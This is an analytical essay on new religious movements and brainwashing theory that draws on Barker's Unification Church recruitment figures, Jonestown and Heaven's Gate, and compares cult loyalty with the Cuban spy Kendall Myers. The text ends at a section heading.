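# New Religious Movements and Cults as Evidence on Loyalty to Invented Belief Systems

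## New religions, invented doctrines and the loyalty expected of a spy

A new religious movement is a religious or quasi-religious group young enough that its first members were converts. The Mormons and the Jehovah's Witnesses began this way in the nineteenth century, and the Church of Scientology, the Unification Church and the Hare Krishna movement came to public notice in the twentieth. Some of these groups have persuaded people to give up careers and savings for a doctrine that hardly anyone around them had heard of. Sociologists have long studied how many people stay committed to such a doctrine, for how long, and what they give up for it. The same questions now apply to newer beliefs, including some that have come out of conversations with chatbots since 2025.

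### The terms, and the quarrel over "cult"

In *The Not-So-New Religious Movements*, the sociologist Barker (2014) defines new religious movements as religions in which most members belong to the first generation. Because the Mormons may still have more converts than members born into the church after five or six generations, she narrows the term to the first generation of members in the first generation of the religion. A looser definition, which includes movements from the nineteenth century on, allows researchers to follow a group after its founders die. Under either definition, converts are the most direct evidence on loyalty to a new doctrine, because somebody had to persuade them to join, while people who grew up in a faith may stay out of habit or for their parents' sake.

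The word "cult" causes more argument. *Field Studies and Religious Movements* notes that the popular press tends to apply it to any group outside the largest denominations. Researchers have used many conflicting definitions. Barker objects to the word on methodological grounds. In everyday speech it already implies brainwashing, financial rackets and sexual abuse, so a researcher who starts by calling a group a cult has assumed that it does such things. She would define the group first and then investigate whether it does them.

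Her neutral term also has a drawback, because it puts Findhorn, a Scottish spiritual community, in the same class as Aum Shinrikyo, whose members released sarin gas in the Tokyo underground. The term "high-demand group" restores some of the distinction without condemning any group in advance. It means a group that asks its members for a great deal of time, money, obedience or separation from outsiders. Jim Jones's Peoples Temple in California was a high-demand group. Roy Wallis, in a chapter of *The Nature of New Religious Movements*, quotes an account of families there who signed over homes, property and pay-cheques. The term also covers strict monastic orders, however old they are.

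An invented belief system is a doctrine with an identifiable recent origin, whether its founder knowingly made it up or sincerely took it for revelation. In another chapter of *The Nature of New Religious Movements*, William Sims Bainbridge and Rodney Stark divide the founding of a cult into two steps. Someone invents a religious idea, and then at least a small group accepts it. In one of their several models of this process, a person in a psychotic episode has a vision that meets his own needs, and his hallucinations convince him that it is true. In another, a sane entrepreneur designs a doctrine as a product and sells it. Bainbridge and Stark think that real founders mix these elements. They are wary of relying on the first model, since the vast majority of mental patients have founded nothing and rejection by society may itself produce symptoms that look like paranoia. An outsider can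 seldom determine how sincere a founder was, but the group's acceptance of the idea is easier to trace because it consists of things that other people did.

Writers on new religions often treat affiliation, belief and commitment as the same thing. Affiliation means being on a group's records, so it includes a person who paid once for initiation into Transcendental Meditation and never meditated again. Belief is agreement and may require no sacrifice, as with a newspaper reader who trusts the horoscope column. Commitment is the willingness to keep making sacrifices, such as the long hours Hare Krishna devotees spent on the street offering books and magazines for donations.

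Obedience means doing what a leader directs. One example comes from the Children of God, a movement that David Berg founded in California in 1968. From the mid-1970s, young members went to bars and nightclubs to win converts and donors, sometimes by sleeping with them. The movement called this practice "flirty fishing" and, Barker notes, officially forbade it in 1987. A member's obedience may not reflect their commitment, since a frightened member may comply with an order while planning to leave, and a devoted one may refuse it.

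### Audiences, clients and converts

Stark and Bainbridge kept "cult" as a neutral technical term and classified cults by how organised they are and how deeply people are involved. The audience cult ranks lowest and has virtually no formal organisation, according to the summary in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society. People read a magazine or attend a lecture and never need to meet one another. A client cult sells a service, such as a course or a healing, and its customers deal with the practitioner much as patients deal with a dentist. Only a cult movement draws people into a community whose members have obligations to the group and to each other.

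The scheme rests on the theory of exchange that Bainbridge and Stark set out in *The Nature of New Religious Movements*. People want some rewards that are very scarce and others, such as eternal life, that nobody can show to exist. They accept "compensators" instead, which are promises, like IOUs, that they must take on faith. A magical cure for headaches is a specific compensator. Heaven is the most general one, since it stands in for an unlimited stream of rewards. Cult movements offer general compensators based on the supernatural, and a group that starts with magical cures often widens its promises until it becomes a religion.

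A doctrine can have an audience, a clientele and a movement at the same time, but these differ greatly in what they reveal about loyalty. A hundred thousand readers may together have given up less than fifty people in a commune did. Audiences and clienteles are also hard to count. To map them across the United States, Bainbridge and Stark (1980), in *Client and Audience Cults in America*, had to combine six directories, *Fate* magazine, Transcendental Meditation's initiation records, classified telephone directories and the Gallup Poll. Such sources show where interest was high, but not who would have made a sacrifice.

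Bainbridge and Stark exclude political movements from their definition of religion because these movements don't involve the supernatural. Yet one of their examples of a compensator is the promise that the poor will be rich after the revolution. If they are right about that, a religious convert and a communist agent rely on much the same kind of promise, and it makes sense to ask which of them will do more for it.

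### Kendall Myers as the yardstick

Spies motivated by ideology set a high standard of loyalty, serving for years in secret, at serious personal risk and often with no fellow believer nearby. Walter Kendall Myers, an American who spied for Cuba from inside the State Department for nearly 30 years, comes close to this description, and court papers document his case unusually well. His case provides five tests of loyalty to any other cause: how quickly it forms, how long it lasts, how much people sacrifice for it, and whether it withstands secrecy and isolation.

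Speed is the time between a person's first close contact with a cause and the first serious undertaking for it. In December 1978 Myers, then a contract instructor at the State Department's training institute, spent two weeks in Cuba at the invitation of a Cuban official who was in fact an intelligence officer. Myers admired the Cuban revolution, which was then not quite twenty years old. About six months later the officer visited him and his future wife, Gwendolyn, in South Dakota, and both agreed to serve as clandestine agents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former State Department Official and Wife Arrested for Serving as Illegal Agents*. Six months is quick, but Myers already had grievances before the trip. *Spies Like Them?* (Diaz, 2009), a pair of blog posts with long extracts from the FBI's affidavit, reproduces his diary of the trip, in which he wrote that he had become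 "so bitter these past few months" about American oil companies and medical care.

The evidence on duration, or length of service, is strong. In conversations that the FBI recorded in 2009, the couple dated their work back 30 years. Investigators found independent support in overseas trips that matched their account and in coded radio messages to their handler from 1996 and 1997. Their effort slackened after Myers retired in 2007. But when an FBI source posing as a Cuban officer approached him in April 2009 with a cigar and birthday greetings, he agreed to a meeting that same evening and offered to bring his wife. The New York Times' *Kendall Myers* (2026) quotes him telling the supposed officer about their time without contact: "We have felt incomplete." He may have wished to please a man he took for a comrade, so the diary, which he wrote before anyone had recruited him, is the better evidence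 of what he felt.

Loyalty can require a person to give things up in daily life and to take risks. Myers gave up little. The Cubans paid him no salary and covered only the price of a shortwave radio and other equipment, but he kept his government pay and a 37-foot yacht. He did risk severe punishment, and in July 2010 a judge sentenced him to life without parole and his wife to 81 months. The couple also agreed to a money judgment of $1,735,054, the amount of his federal salary, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former State Department Official Sentenced to Life in Prison*. He died in a prison medical centre in March 2026, aged 88, according to Infobae's *Kendall Myers, estadounidense que espiaba para Cuba, muere a los 88 años* (2026).

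He still professed his convictions after his arrest. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Analyst sentenced for spying for Cuba* reports that he told the court the couple's overriding aim had been to help the Cuban people defend their revolution. When he explained that they had tried to report American policy accurately and warn Cuba of threats, the judge interjected, "At the expense of the United States". But even this loyalty had limits once the case was lost, since by then he had agreed to cooperate with the government he had deceived.

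Myers was very good at secrecy. From at least 1983 until 2007 he made false statements to the investigators who checked his fitness for a security clearance. He usually carried information out of the building in his head or in notes. Cuban intelligence had told him to seek a post at either the State Department or the CIA. The couple preferred the State Department because the CIA used the polygraph and Myers, as Gwendolyn put it, was "not a very good liar". A convert who preaches on street corners never has to pass as an unbeliever, however much he gives up for his cause.

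Myers had company in his beliefs, so his loyalty was tested less severely than that of a believer who held out alone for decades. He had no known ally at the office, but he went home every night to a wife who shared the cause and processed the papers. According to the affidavit in Diaz, Cuban intelligence sometimes used married couples as "paired" agents. Myers also had handlers, meetings in half a dozen countries, medals, and an evening with Fidel Castro in 1995. At the end of one meeting with the FBI's source, the couple sent "hugs" to their friends in Cuba.

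The five results could differ. A family that gave its house to the Peoples Temple sacrificed more day to day than Myers ever did, alongside hundreds of people who were doing the same.

### How the evidence can mislead

Membership figures are the first thing to distrust. A movement has an incentive to report a large number, and it can often do so without lying by counting everyone who ever took a course or signed a form. That total can never fall, and it would keep rising even if every past member had left, as long as a few new people signed up each month.

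Personal accounts have a different fault, because each party selects what to report. Barker describes how members present what outsiders will think good and keep quiet about embarrassing secrets, campaigners against cults collect the bad and pass over the ordinary, and journalists need a story that will hold an audience. Much of the testimony therefore comes from loyal members or angry former members. Someone who attended for four months in her twenties, got bored and went back to college has little reason to write a memoir. Readers of memoirs would hardly guess that, as Barker observes, it is not uncommon for new converts to leave as quickly as they joined.

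Whole movements go missing from the evidence in the same way. Inform, a British charity that gathers information on minority religions, had more than 4,500 organisations on file when Barker wrote, and she thought that far more existed. Not all new religions last beyond a generation or two. The sociologist Colin Campbell, in a 1972 passage quoted in Lewis (2013), called cults "by definition a largely transitory phenomenon". Perhaps most would-be founders never convince a second person. The few movements that most people can name became famous because they lasted and grew, like the Mormons, or because they ended in mass death, like the Peoples Temple. Neither group is a sound basis for inferring the usual strength of an invented doctrine, because both leave out the movements that faded and the founders who attracted no one.

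The evidence on spies is also skewed, because the public learns mainly about those who were caught. James Olson, a former CIA counterintelligence chief, told The New York Times that ideological spies are the toughest to catch because they show no flashy spending, so the known cases may leave out some of the longest-serving agents. They also leave out people who passed a document or two, lost their nerve and stopped. The Myers case shows how far loyalty to a cause can go, but it can't be treated as typical.

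Retention rates, the share of a starting group still involved after a stated time, can mislead as badly as any of this, though they look more solid. Suppose a hypothetical movement holds an introductory weekend for 1,000 people, and 80 of them join. A year later 50 of those 80 are still members, and after two years 40 are.

| Who counts as the starting group | Size | Still members two years after the weekend | Loss |
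|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who attended the weekend | 1,000 | 40 | 96% |
| Everyone who joined | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Members who had lasted one year | 50 | 40 | 20% |

All three percentages are correct and describe the same 40 people. A defender of the movement can cite the 96% to show that its methods overpower hardly anyone, while a critic can cite the 20% to show that people who settle in rarely get out. The 96% mostly measures how strongly the weekend attracts people, and the 20% measures the movement's hold on those who have already proved willing to stay. Published rates for real movements also start from different groups, so two rates are comparable only if the starting group and the length of time match.

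The middle row is the closest equivalent to Myers's espionage, since he had agreed to serve before his 30 years began. An equivalent of the top row would require knowing how many other Americans Cuban officers met at lectures and invited to Havana without recruiting them, but the court papers do not give that number.

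## The view that techniques of influence override choice

Some researchers explain extreme loyalty almost without reference to doctrine. They hold that a group can make people devoted to nearly any set of ideas if it controls whom they talk to, how they spend their time and what they must do to be accepted. Popular writers call this brainwashing. The American journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word in 1951, translating a Chinese colloquialism for ridding people of their old beliefs. The word spread with reports that some American prisoners in the Korean War had adopted their captors' politics.

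The best argument for the view is that some members did things they would not have agreed to before they joined. In *The process of brainwashing*, the psychologist Margaret Thaler Singer describes Ron Luff, a former Navy petty officer with an excellent record, who helped his religious leader murder an Ohio family of five. Little in Luff's earlier life explains this, so Singer looks to what happened to him inside the group.

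### Lifton's themes and Singer's conditions

The theory began with the study of political indoctrination. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton (1961) used his study of Chinese Communist "thought reform" to propose eight themes for judging a controlling environment.

| Theme | What the group does | Intended effect on the member |
|---|---|---|
| Milieu control | Restricts contact, reading and private talk | Cannot check the group's claims |
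| Mystical manipulation | Arranges experiences that seem spontaneous | Feels chosen for a higher purpose |
| Demand for purity | Divides everything into good and evil | Feels constant guilt and shame |
| Confession | Requires members to expose their faults | Surrenders privacy and seeks forgiveness |
| Sacred science | Presents doctrine as both holy and proven | Feels guilty and afraid when doubting |
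| Loading the language | Replaces argument with stock phrases | Loses the words for objections |
| Doctrine over person | Reinterprets the member's past and perceptions | Distrusts his or her own experience |
| Dispensing of existence | Treats outsiders as lesser beings | Sees leaving as a fall into nothing |

Milieu control comes first because the other seven techniques depend on it. Once members hear few outside opinions, the group can set a standard of purity that nobody meets and then offer forgiveness for falling short. Members learn to blame their faults on the outside world. Denouncing it relieves their guilt, so the guiltier they feel, the more they come to hate outsiders.

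Lifton doubted that these techniques work completely. He wrote that control over communication never becomes absolute and that constant manipulation can wear away even strong trust. Members who lose that trust may survive by reading cues and anticipating what the leaders want. Compulsory confession also turns into a performance and creates new secrets, often doubts about the movement itself. A group could apply all eight themes and still have members who obey without being committed.

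Singer adapted these ideas to groups that do not hold their members captive. In her account, leaders hide that they intend to change recruits, and they do it in steps too small to notice. They fill recruits' time, sometimes by having them chant during the lunch hour at their ordinary jobs. Many groups also press members to give up careers, savings and old friends, which makes them dependent on the group. Leaders then punish traces of the old identity, reward the new one and treat every objection as a defect in the person who raised it. For example, when one man doubted that he could kill his father if ordered to, his superior told him he needed more courses.

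Singer gives an example of how a group might teach the new behaviour. Newcomers played a form of dodge ball whose complicated, changing rules only old members knew. Everyone then gathered to confess past misdeeds, and the newcomers, who had just failed at the game, could finally do something well. Singer adds a finding from social psychology that people who commit themselves to an idea in public generally go on to act in line with it. Since nobody visibly forced them, they conclude that the belief is their own. She fits the process to the psychologist Edgar Schein's three stages of unfreezing, changing and refreezing, in which the group unsettles the old self, offers a new one and then rewards the member for keeping it.

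She concedes that these programmes do not work on everyone and do not change people permanently. She writes that the vast majority of those who leave drop the group's beliefs and resume their former lives. If so, such programmes would be a poor way to make spies, who spend their working lives among the people they are supposed to oppose.

### The psychologists, the courts and the deprogrammers

The American Psychological Association appointed Singer to lead a task force on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion. In May 1987 the association's Board of Social and Ethical Responsibility refused to accept the task force's report, writing that it lacked "scientific rigor" and an even-handed approach (American Psychological Association, 1987). One outside reviewer, Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi, wrote that brainwashing was not a recognised theoretical concept and explained nothing. Another, Jeffrey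 Fisher, complained that the report used anecdotes and unrepresentative cases and drew conclusions that went beyond the evidence.

The board said that it did not have enough information to take a position, though opponents of the theory have sometimes treated its decision as a refutation. Fisher began his review by noting that the field had no good, hard data. The psychologists rejected a badly supported report, which left open whether better evidence could support the theory.

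American courts had to consider the theory because former members relied on it in lawsuits and defendants used it to excuse crimes. In October 1988 the California Supreme Court ruled 6 to 1 that two former members of the Unification Church could sue it for fraud. They said recruiters had denied belonging to the church and then used subtle mind control to convert them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Church Can Be Sued on Recruiting*, Justice Stanley Mosk saw no constitutional barrier to suing a church for deceiving people into undergoing coercive persuasion without their knowledge or consent. The ruling allowed the claims to go to trial and rested on the alleged deception, so it did not establish that the church could overpower anyone's will.

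Federal judges were less receptive. In 1988 an appeals court held that a trial judge should not have let Singer testify that Transcendental Meditation had brainwashed a man. The court found no evidence of a significant scientific following for her theory that thought reform can work without physical threats. In *United States v. Fishman*, Judge D. Lowell Jensen (1990) excluded similar testimony from Singer and the social psychologist Richard Ofshe. The defendant, charged with eleven counts of mail fraud, blamed Scientology's influence for his state of mind. Jensen contrasted a mugger with a knife, whom most people obey, with a harmless beggar, whom some people refuse. He wrote that scientists agreed the mugger's threat could overcome an average person's will, but did not agree that persuasion without force could do so, or on how to measure such an effect.

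Jensen was applying a rule that admitted expert theories only if they were generally accepted in their field. He had received equal numbers of statements from reputable scholars on each side, so he could exclude the testimony without deciding who was right. He also rejected the government's claim that Lifton and Schein had regarded extreme force as essential.

Deprogrammers acted on the theory outside the courtroom. Families hired them to take a relative away from a group, often by abduction, and to argue against its teachings for days until the person gave them up. Successes seemed to confirm that the loyalty had depended on the group's surroundings. But deprogramming also subjected people to the kind of control that Lifton described, so their renunciations are weak evidence about how their faith arose. The sociologists Stuart Wright and James Beckford found that people who had left on their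 own were less hostile to their former movements than those removed by deprogrammers. Courts that heard mostly from deprogrammed witnesses would have heard harsher accounts of the movements.

The label "brainwashing" could also be applied very broadly. In *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology*, Kent and Lindquist (2020) recount a lawyer's description of winning a case about a kidnapped convert. Part of the evidence of brainwashing was that the convert had left medical school to work as a janitor and meditate. The psychologist Dick Anthony, who heard the lawyer speak, had left graduate school after first encountering the teachings of the Indian guru Meher Baba, and had spent a year writing mystical poetry and working in a bookshop. Anthony became one of the most persistent critics of brainwashing theory. Kent and Lindquist suggest that his history shaped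 his position, though they note that some defenders of the theory had spent years in political cults.

### Zablocki's reply: indoctrination makes leaving harder

The strongest evidence against a simple theory of brainwashing is that most people who encountered these groups either did not join or soon left. Kent and Lindquist report that Barker's 1984 study of the Unification Church found that most people who attended the church's workshops did not convert, and that many converts later left. Singer answers that many recruits do succumb, and that more succumb when the programme is better organised. This reply is hard to test unless researchers measure how well a programme is organised before they count its converts.

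The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki (2005) has a better answer, because his theory of brainwashing applies only to people who have already joined. He assumes that charismatic leaders can attract plenty of followers by ordinary charm and persuasion. Brainwashing, in his sense, happens only in some groups, and its purpose is to produce "deployable agents", who go on obeying when nobody is watching, even against their own interests. A low conversion rate at a workshop is therefore not evidence against his theory.

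Zablocki divides the process into three phases:

1. Identity stripping attaches guilt or confusion to the member's old convictions and relationships, leaving a need for new ones.
2. In identification, the member imitates the group and comes to rely on it for beliefs and comfort. Assault alternates with leniency throughout, and members repeatedly confess and revise their confessions.
3. In symbolic death and rebirth, the member comes to feel that the new convictions are his or her own and takes pride in them.

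Members should become ready to accept whatever the leader currently teaches and, at the same time, come to depend on belonging for their self-esteem. Both changes raise exit costs, which Zablocki defines by the size of the bribe it would take to get someone to leave. Someone who would leave for $1,000 has lower exit costs than someone who would refuse anything under $1 million. In a cult, exit costs are mostly emotional and spiritual, and when they are high enough, almost any demand seems better than expulsion.

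Zablocki also explains why a leader would indoctrinate members. Watching them takes a lot of resources and is often impossible when they work far away, so indoctrination is worthwhile if it uses fewer resources than it saves on surveillance. This can be tested, because surveillance should fall after members complete the process. If a group's members obey only while the indoctrination continues, his hypothesis about deployability fails for that group.

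The high rate of unaided departures is still a problem for Zablocki, because many who leave were members and not just visitors. He could reply that most of them left before completing the indoctrination process. To test this, a researcher would have to compare members of the same group who had and had not completed it, over the same number of years, and allow for the likelihood that the keenest people volunteered for it. Exit costs are also hard to measure. Zablocki infers them from members' panic at the thought of separation, but people may panic because their home and all their friends are inside the group, whether or not anyone indoctrinated them.

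Anthony's main objection was that any such theory implies the destruction of free will, which nobody can observe. Zablocki identified 98 propositions in Anthony's critique and judged that none was at once relevant, correct and in conflict with his theory. He was assessing criticism of his own work, but he was right to separate the question of free will from that of social pressure. His theory concerns how a group makes leaving harder, which a researcher can study without settling any philosophical question.

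Cowan (2014), in *Conversion to New Religious Movements*, considers the brainwashing hypothesis debunked and argues that it ignores religious choice. He adds that many of the supposed techniques are common in traditions that nobody campaigns against. Zablocki could accept this last point, since he treats control as a matter of degree. His theory would then also apply to strict religious orders and lose much of its force as an accusation against new religions.

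### Lalich and choice inside narrow limits

Janja Lalich, a sociologist who had spent years in a left-wing group, the Democratic Workers Party, tried to explain how members could choose freely and still be trapped. She called this condition "bounded choice". In the passages Kent and Lindquist quote, she writes that the group has "restricted and distorted" members' free will without taking it away, and that members remain responsible for what they do. Like Zablocki, she thinks groups do not typically use brainwashing to recruit members.

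Her 2004 book describes four parts of the system. Followers feel bound to honour a leader's authority, and a belief system promises salvation to those who transform themselves. Rules and penalties control behaviour, while the example of other members makes that behaviour seem natural. Each decision follows sensibly from the last, but the member judges all of them by standards the group supplies. Disobedience comes to mean giving up one's purpose in life, so a devoted member may never seriously consider it.

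Barker, long the best-known critic of the simple theory, later moved closer to this position. After interviewing a woman who had been groomed as a suicide bomber, she wrote that social pressures had arguably controlled the woman's mind to an "almost irresistible" degree. Kent and Lindquist suggest that this may settle the argument over free will and brainwashing, but a cautious statement about one case is weak evidence for that conclusion.

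### Peoples Temple, 1955 to 1978

Jim Jones founded Peoples Temple in Indianapolis in the mid-1950s as a racially integrated church. In 1965 he moved to northern California with a core of followers, and in the early 1970s the Temple expanded in San Francisco and Los Angeles. Several thousand people belonged over the years, and many left. In 1974 members began clearing land in Guyana for the Jonestown settlement, and in 1977, as the American press began to investigate, hundreds moved there. Jonestown came close to Lifton's description of milieu control. Jones's voice came over loudspeakers, leaders censored the mail and held passports, and the nearest town was miles away through the jungle. Jones also had the residents rehearse mass suicide.

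On 18 November 1978, after Congressman Leo Ryan visited Jonestown and a small group of residents asked to leave with him, Peoples Temple gunmen killed Ryan and four others at a nearby airstrip. At the settlement, 909 people died that day, nearly all from poison. About 300 were children, who could not consent, and adults gave many of them the poison. Armed guards stood around the adults. On a tape recording of the gathering, a woman named Christine Miller argues that the children deserve to live, and other members shout her down. Some speakers thank Jim Jones and seem willing to die. Witnesses described others who resisted, and some adults apparently died by injection. Parents who drank the poison after watching a child die are hard to classify as either willing or forced. American pathologists performed only seven autopsies, so nobody can say how many adults consented.

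Jonestown is therefore strong evidence of what a closed settlement with armed guards can bring about, but weaker evidence that persuasion alone caused the deaths. Georgetown, Guyana's capital, provides a better test of obedience without surveillance. When the order to die reached members there by radio, one woman died with her three children. Dozens of others, including sons of Jones, did not obey. They had belonged to the same movement and heard the same teaching, but the guards could not reach them.

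### Heaven's Gate, 1975 to 1997

Marshall Applewhite, a former music professor, and Bonnie Nettles, a nurse, led Heaven's Gate without armed guards. They taught that a spacecraft would carry prepared followers to a higher level of existence. In September 1975 about twenty people abandoned their homes after a meeting in Waldport, Oregon. The group soon grew to perhaps 200 members, then lost more than half of them within about a year. In 1976 the leaders stopped recruiting and imposed strict communal discipline on those who remained, with uniform clothing, assigned partners, celibacy and little contact with their families.

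Membership continued to fall, and Nettles died of cancer in 1985. When Applewhite and 38 followers killed themselves in March 1997, some had been members for over twenty years. Most had recorded calm farewell messages. Members had always been free to leave, and many had left.

Lalich, whose book examines the group at length, sees their deaths as a nearly pure case of bounded choice, in which adults acted willingly but their world had left them only one honourable option. The early losses suggest another possible explanation. If well over half of the followers left before the discipline had fully developed, those who remained were probably the most devoted from the start, and two more decades of departures would have filtered them further. The discipline may have deepened their loyalty, but we can't tell by how much from studying only those who stayed. Two former members who still believed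 also killed themselves, in May 1997 and February 1998. Both were living outside the group at the time, which counts against Singer's claim that such beliefs fade once people leave the environment.

### Predictions for a newly invented cause

If the view is right, the age and plausibility of a doctrine should matter very little. A cause invented last year could hold people as firmly as Marxism, provided its leaders could control whom members saw, how they spent their time and the approval they depended on. Such a cause should produce a small, highly obedient core within a larger and looser membership. A doctrine that people meet only through books or broadcasts should produce few deployable agents, however many people it reaches, because nobody can isolate them.

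When such a believer goes out alone, Singer would expect the loyalty to weaken, as it apparently did in Georgetown, while Zablocki would expect at least some obedience to last, though not necessarily for ever. Neither theory explains much about Kendall Myers, who agreed to spy for Cuba without going through anything like these programmes. He then spent nearly 30 years among American colleagues and newspapers, and his handlers controlled very little of what he heard.

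## The view that most recruits refuse or soon leave

Most sociologists who studied new religions in the 1970s and 1980s rejected the idea that these groups overpowered their members. The sociologist Thomas Robbins observed that a charge of coercion shifts the argument from a group's beliefs and aims to how people enter and leave it, and in *Constructing cultist mind control* he treats the charge as an interpretation that needs examining. Other researchers counted how many people joined and stayed. They found that most people whom a group tried hard to recruit refused, and that many of those who joined left within a couple of years. On this view, a new religion suits a few people very well, and they make up most of its loyal core.

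### How people joined the Unification Church

The most thorough counts concern the Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon founded in Seoul in 1954. He sent missionaries to Japan and the West later that decade. According to *The Unification Church* (Barker, 2018), they had perhaps a couple of hundred Western converts by the end of the 1960s, and the church became widely known only after Moon moved to the United States and toured the country in the early 1970s. Its main text, *Divine Principle*, teaches that Adam and Eve fell through sexual sin and that Jesus died before he could marry and found a sinless family. It also teaches that a new Messiah would be born in Korea between 1917 and 1930, and Moon was born there in 1920.

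Western members, whom outsiders called Moonies, were mostly young, white, middle-class and well educated. They spent long hours raising money and looking for recruits in the street. Moon chose husbands and wives for them, sometimes pairing people who had no common language. Barker thinks that the teaching itself appealed to a considerable number of people, and that outsiders, puzzled by all this, often ignored this simple reason for joining.

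Members recruited by striking up conversations in the street and inviting strangers to a centre. Some visitors then agreed to a residential workshop, typically two days long, and those still interested could go on to longer ones. In *Tuna-fishing Messiah*, a review of Barker's book on the church, Sexton (1984) describes hosts who never left a guest alone, paid constant compliments (someone in Liverpool told Barker that she had a beautiful nose) and held back important information about the church.

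Some people joined very quickly. A Finnish woman told The Spectator (1981) that she had come to London to work at Selfridges, met another Finn in the street a few weeks later, and joined the church "almost at once". She decided much faster than Kendall Myers did when he agreed to spy, but a reporter visiting the church would not have met most of the people who refused to join.

### Barker's count of workshop guests in 1979

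Barker came to the subject through Matthew, a church member and Cambridge history graduate who worried that a sociologist was about to describe the church using only press reports and one unhappy former member. He asked whether she would study it if she had access. Barker and the church took about two years to agree terms, as Barker (2011) recounts in *Stepping out of the ivory tower*. She insisted on independent funding and a complete list of British members, so that she could choose interviewees at random. The church worried that the list might reach journalists or deprogrammers, so it supplied members' dates of birth and joining but not their full names.

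Her interviews usually lasted eight hours or more. She also stayed in church centres for days or weeks at a time and gave questionnaires to members and to control groups from outside the movement. An archive entry by Field, *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church*, lists 224 British members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend them in 1978 and 1979.

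The part of her work that matters for the question of brainwashing is a follow-up of more than 1,000 people who agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. She recorded how many joined and how many were still members two years later. The group included guests who went home unimpressed.

| Stage | Share of workshop guests | Out of every 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Attended a workshop in 1979 | 100% | 1,000 |
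| Had no further involvement | about 90% | about 900 |
| Joined for more than a week | about 8% | about 80 |
| Still members in 1981 | under 4% | fewer than 40 |

The missing 2% or so presumably kept some contact with the church but did not join for as long as a week. Since the share who became long-term members was below 4%, the church had to persuade more than 25 people to attend a weekend workshop for every one who was still a member two years later.

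Many more people visited a centre but never went to a workshop. The encyclopedia article *The Making of a Moonie*, on Barker's book of the same name, quotes a summary of her findings, according to which fewer than one in 200 visitors were still in the movement two years later.

Accounts of her study differ on the middle of the sequence. Sexton gives 10% for those who joined for more than a week, while the encyclopedia article's summary has "fewer than 25%", which may include people who only went on to further workshops. But in every account, about one guest in twenty, or fewer, remained after a year or two.

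Turnover on this scale also explains an argument Barker had on the radio. When she said that the church had fewer than 150 members in Britain, the chair of FAIR, a group that campaigned against the church, protested that he knew of hundreds who had joined. Both could have been right, since hundreds may join a movement that never has more than 150 members at once. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, estimated that in the West the church never had more than 10,000 full-time members, although 30,000 or more people may have passed through it during the 1970s.

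Neither the church nor its opponents had much reason to correct the impression that members stayed for good. Barker notes in *New Religious Movements* that movements dislike admitting that members have found them unsatisfactory, while campaigners who believe in irresistible mind control are reluctant to acknowledge that its victims regularly leave.

### Galanter, Levine and the Montreal surveys

The psychiatrist Marc Galanter carried out a similar study in the United States at about the same time. Galanter (1980), in *Psychological induction into the large-group*, gave psychological tests at several points to 104 people who attended the first workshop in a planned 21-day sequence. After the first two days, 71% dropped out, or about 74 people. Of the original group, 9% eventually joined, or about nine people. Fewer than 6% were still affiliated after a year.

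Nine joiners are too few to support a precise rate, since one or two different decisions would noticeably change the share who stayed. Still, Galanter and Barker began with comparable groups in different countries and got nearly the same result for joining, so it is unlikely that either studied unusually weak recruiters.

Writers often cite two other studies alongside these, but those studies began with different sets of people. In *Radical Departures* (1984), the psychiatrist Saul Levine followed young people who had already joined intense groups of several kinds, and reported that most returned home within two years. His finding can be compared with what happened to the 80 in every 1,000 who joined in Barker's study, but not with the 900 who left after the workshop.

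Frederick Bird and William Reimer (1982) surveyed Montreal residents about new religious and "para-religious" movements, which included meditation and self-improvement courses as well as religions. They found that many people had taken part at some time and that most of them had stopped. But they counted everyone who had ever taken part, and many of the dropouts had only been clients. Giving up a meditation course is a much smaller step than leaving a commune whose leader you had accepted as the Messiah. The surveys are mainly useful for showing how commonly people try new beliefs and move on.

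### Whether 4% is a low yield

Defenders of thought-reform theory have read Barker's figures as showing that the church's workshops were remarkably successful. Nearly 4% of the guests gave up their ordinary lives to work for Moon. By comparison, they point out, only about 1% of the people at Billy Graham's evangelical crusades came forward when he called for converts, and those who did went back afterwards to their families and jobs.

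This is a fair warning against treating 4% as negligible, but it compares a decision made on one evening with membership two years later. The guests who were still members in 1981 had spent those two years with the church, so the weekend alone did not produce the 4%.

The audiences also differed. Barker argued that people who agreed to attend a workshop were already far more disposed to accept the church's offer than the general public. They had talked to a stranger, probably visited a centre, and agreed to spend days with a religious group they hardly knew. Measured from the first visit to a centre, the church's yield was under 0.5%, lower than Graham's. Crusade audiences were also self-selected, and many must have been churchgoers already, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

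The critics are more convincing when they argue that a low success rate doesn't prove a technique of influence ineffective. It might work powerfully on a minority, just as a painkiller may be effective even though some patients feel no relief. They add that mind control should be identified by the conditions a group creates, whatever proportion of people it recruits. By that definition, Barker's numbers don't count against the theory even if 90% of guests refuse, but its supporters then need some other way to show that the remaining 10% did not simply like what they heard.

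In a brief to the California Supreme Court, the American Psychological Association (1987) and 23 scholars and other professionals argued that experts could define in advance a type of person who is especially susceptible, then show that people of that type typically join. It might then be reasonable to call the workshops coercive for those people, although the trait they share might be something as harmless as a desire for community. Singer and her fellow expert Samuel Benson had not tried to define such a group. Singer did not dispute the statistics, and had accepted their general validity in a 1984 deposition.

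Barker was one of the brief's signatories, so it is not independent support for her. The association's board soon reconsidered and "voted, narrowly, to withdraw" from the brief, according to a later memo (American Psychological Association, 1989). The association gave procedural reasons and said it had never rejected the brief as inaccurate in substance.

Barker used her control groups to look for a susceptible type. Contrary to the theory, the guests who might have been expected to be most vulnerable to persuasion were among those who did not join. Still, she wrote in an early article, *Living Divine Principle*, that it would be foolhardy to rule out brainwashing in every case, but that it could account for only an insignificant part of the membership. In her book she placed the answer much nearer to rational choice than to irresistible brainwashing.

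Deception is harder to reconcile with this view, because people can't properly choose something that others have hidden from them. Sexton reports from Barker's book that 18% of American members admitted they realised only after joining that the group was Moon's church. Galanter concluded from talking to members that deceptive methods had brought in about half of new recruits during the peak years of the early 1970s. These people had chosen only to spend an interesting weekend with friendly strangers. Deception explains less well why they stayed, since they eventually found out whose church it was and could decide again.

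### Why joining and staying need separate figures

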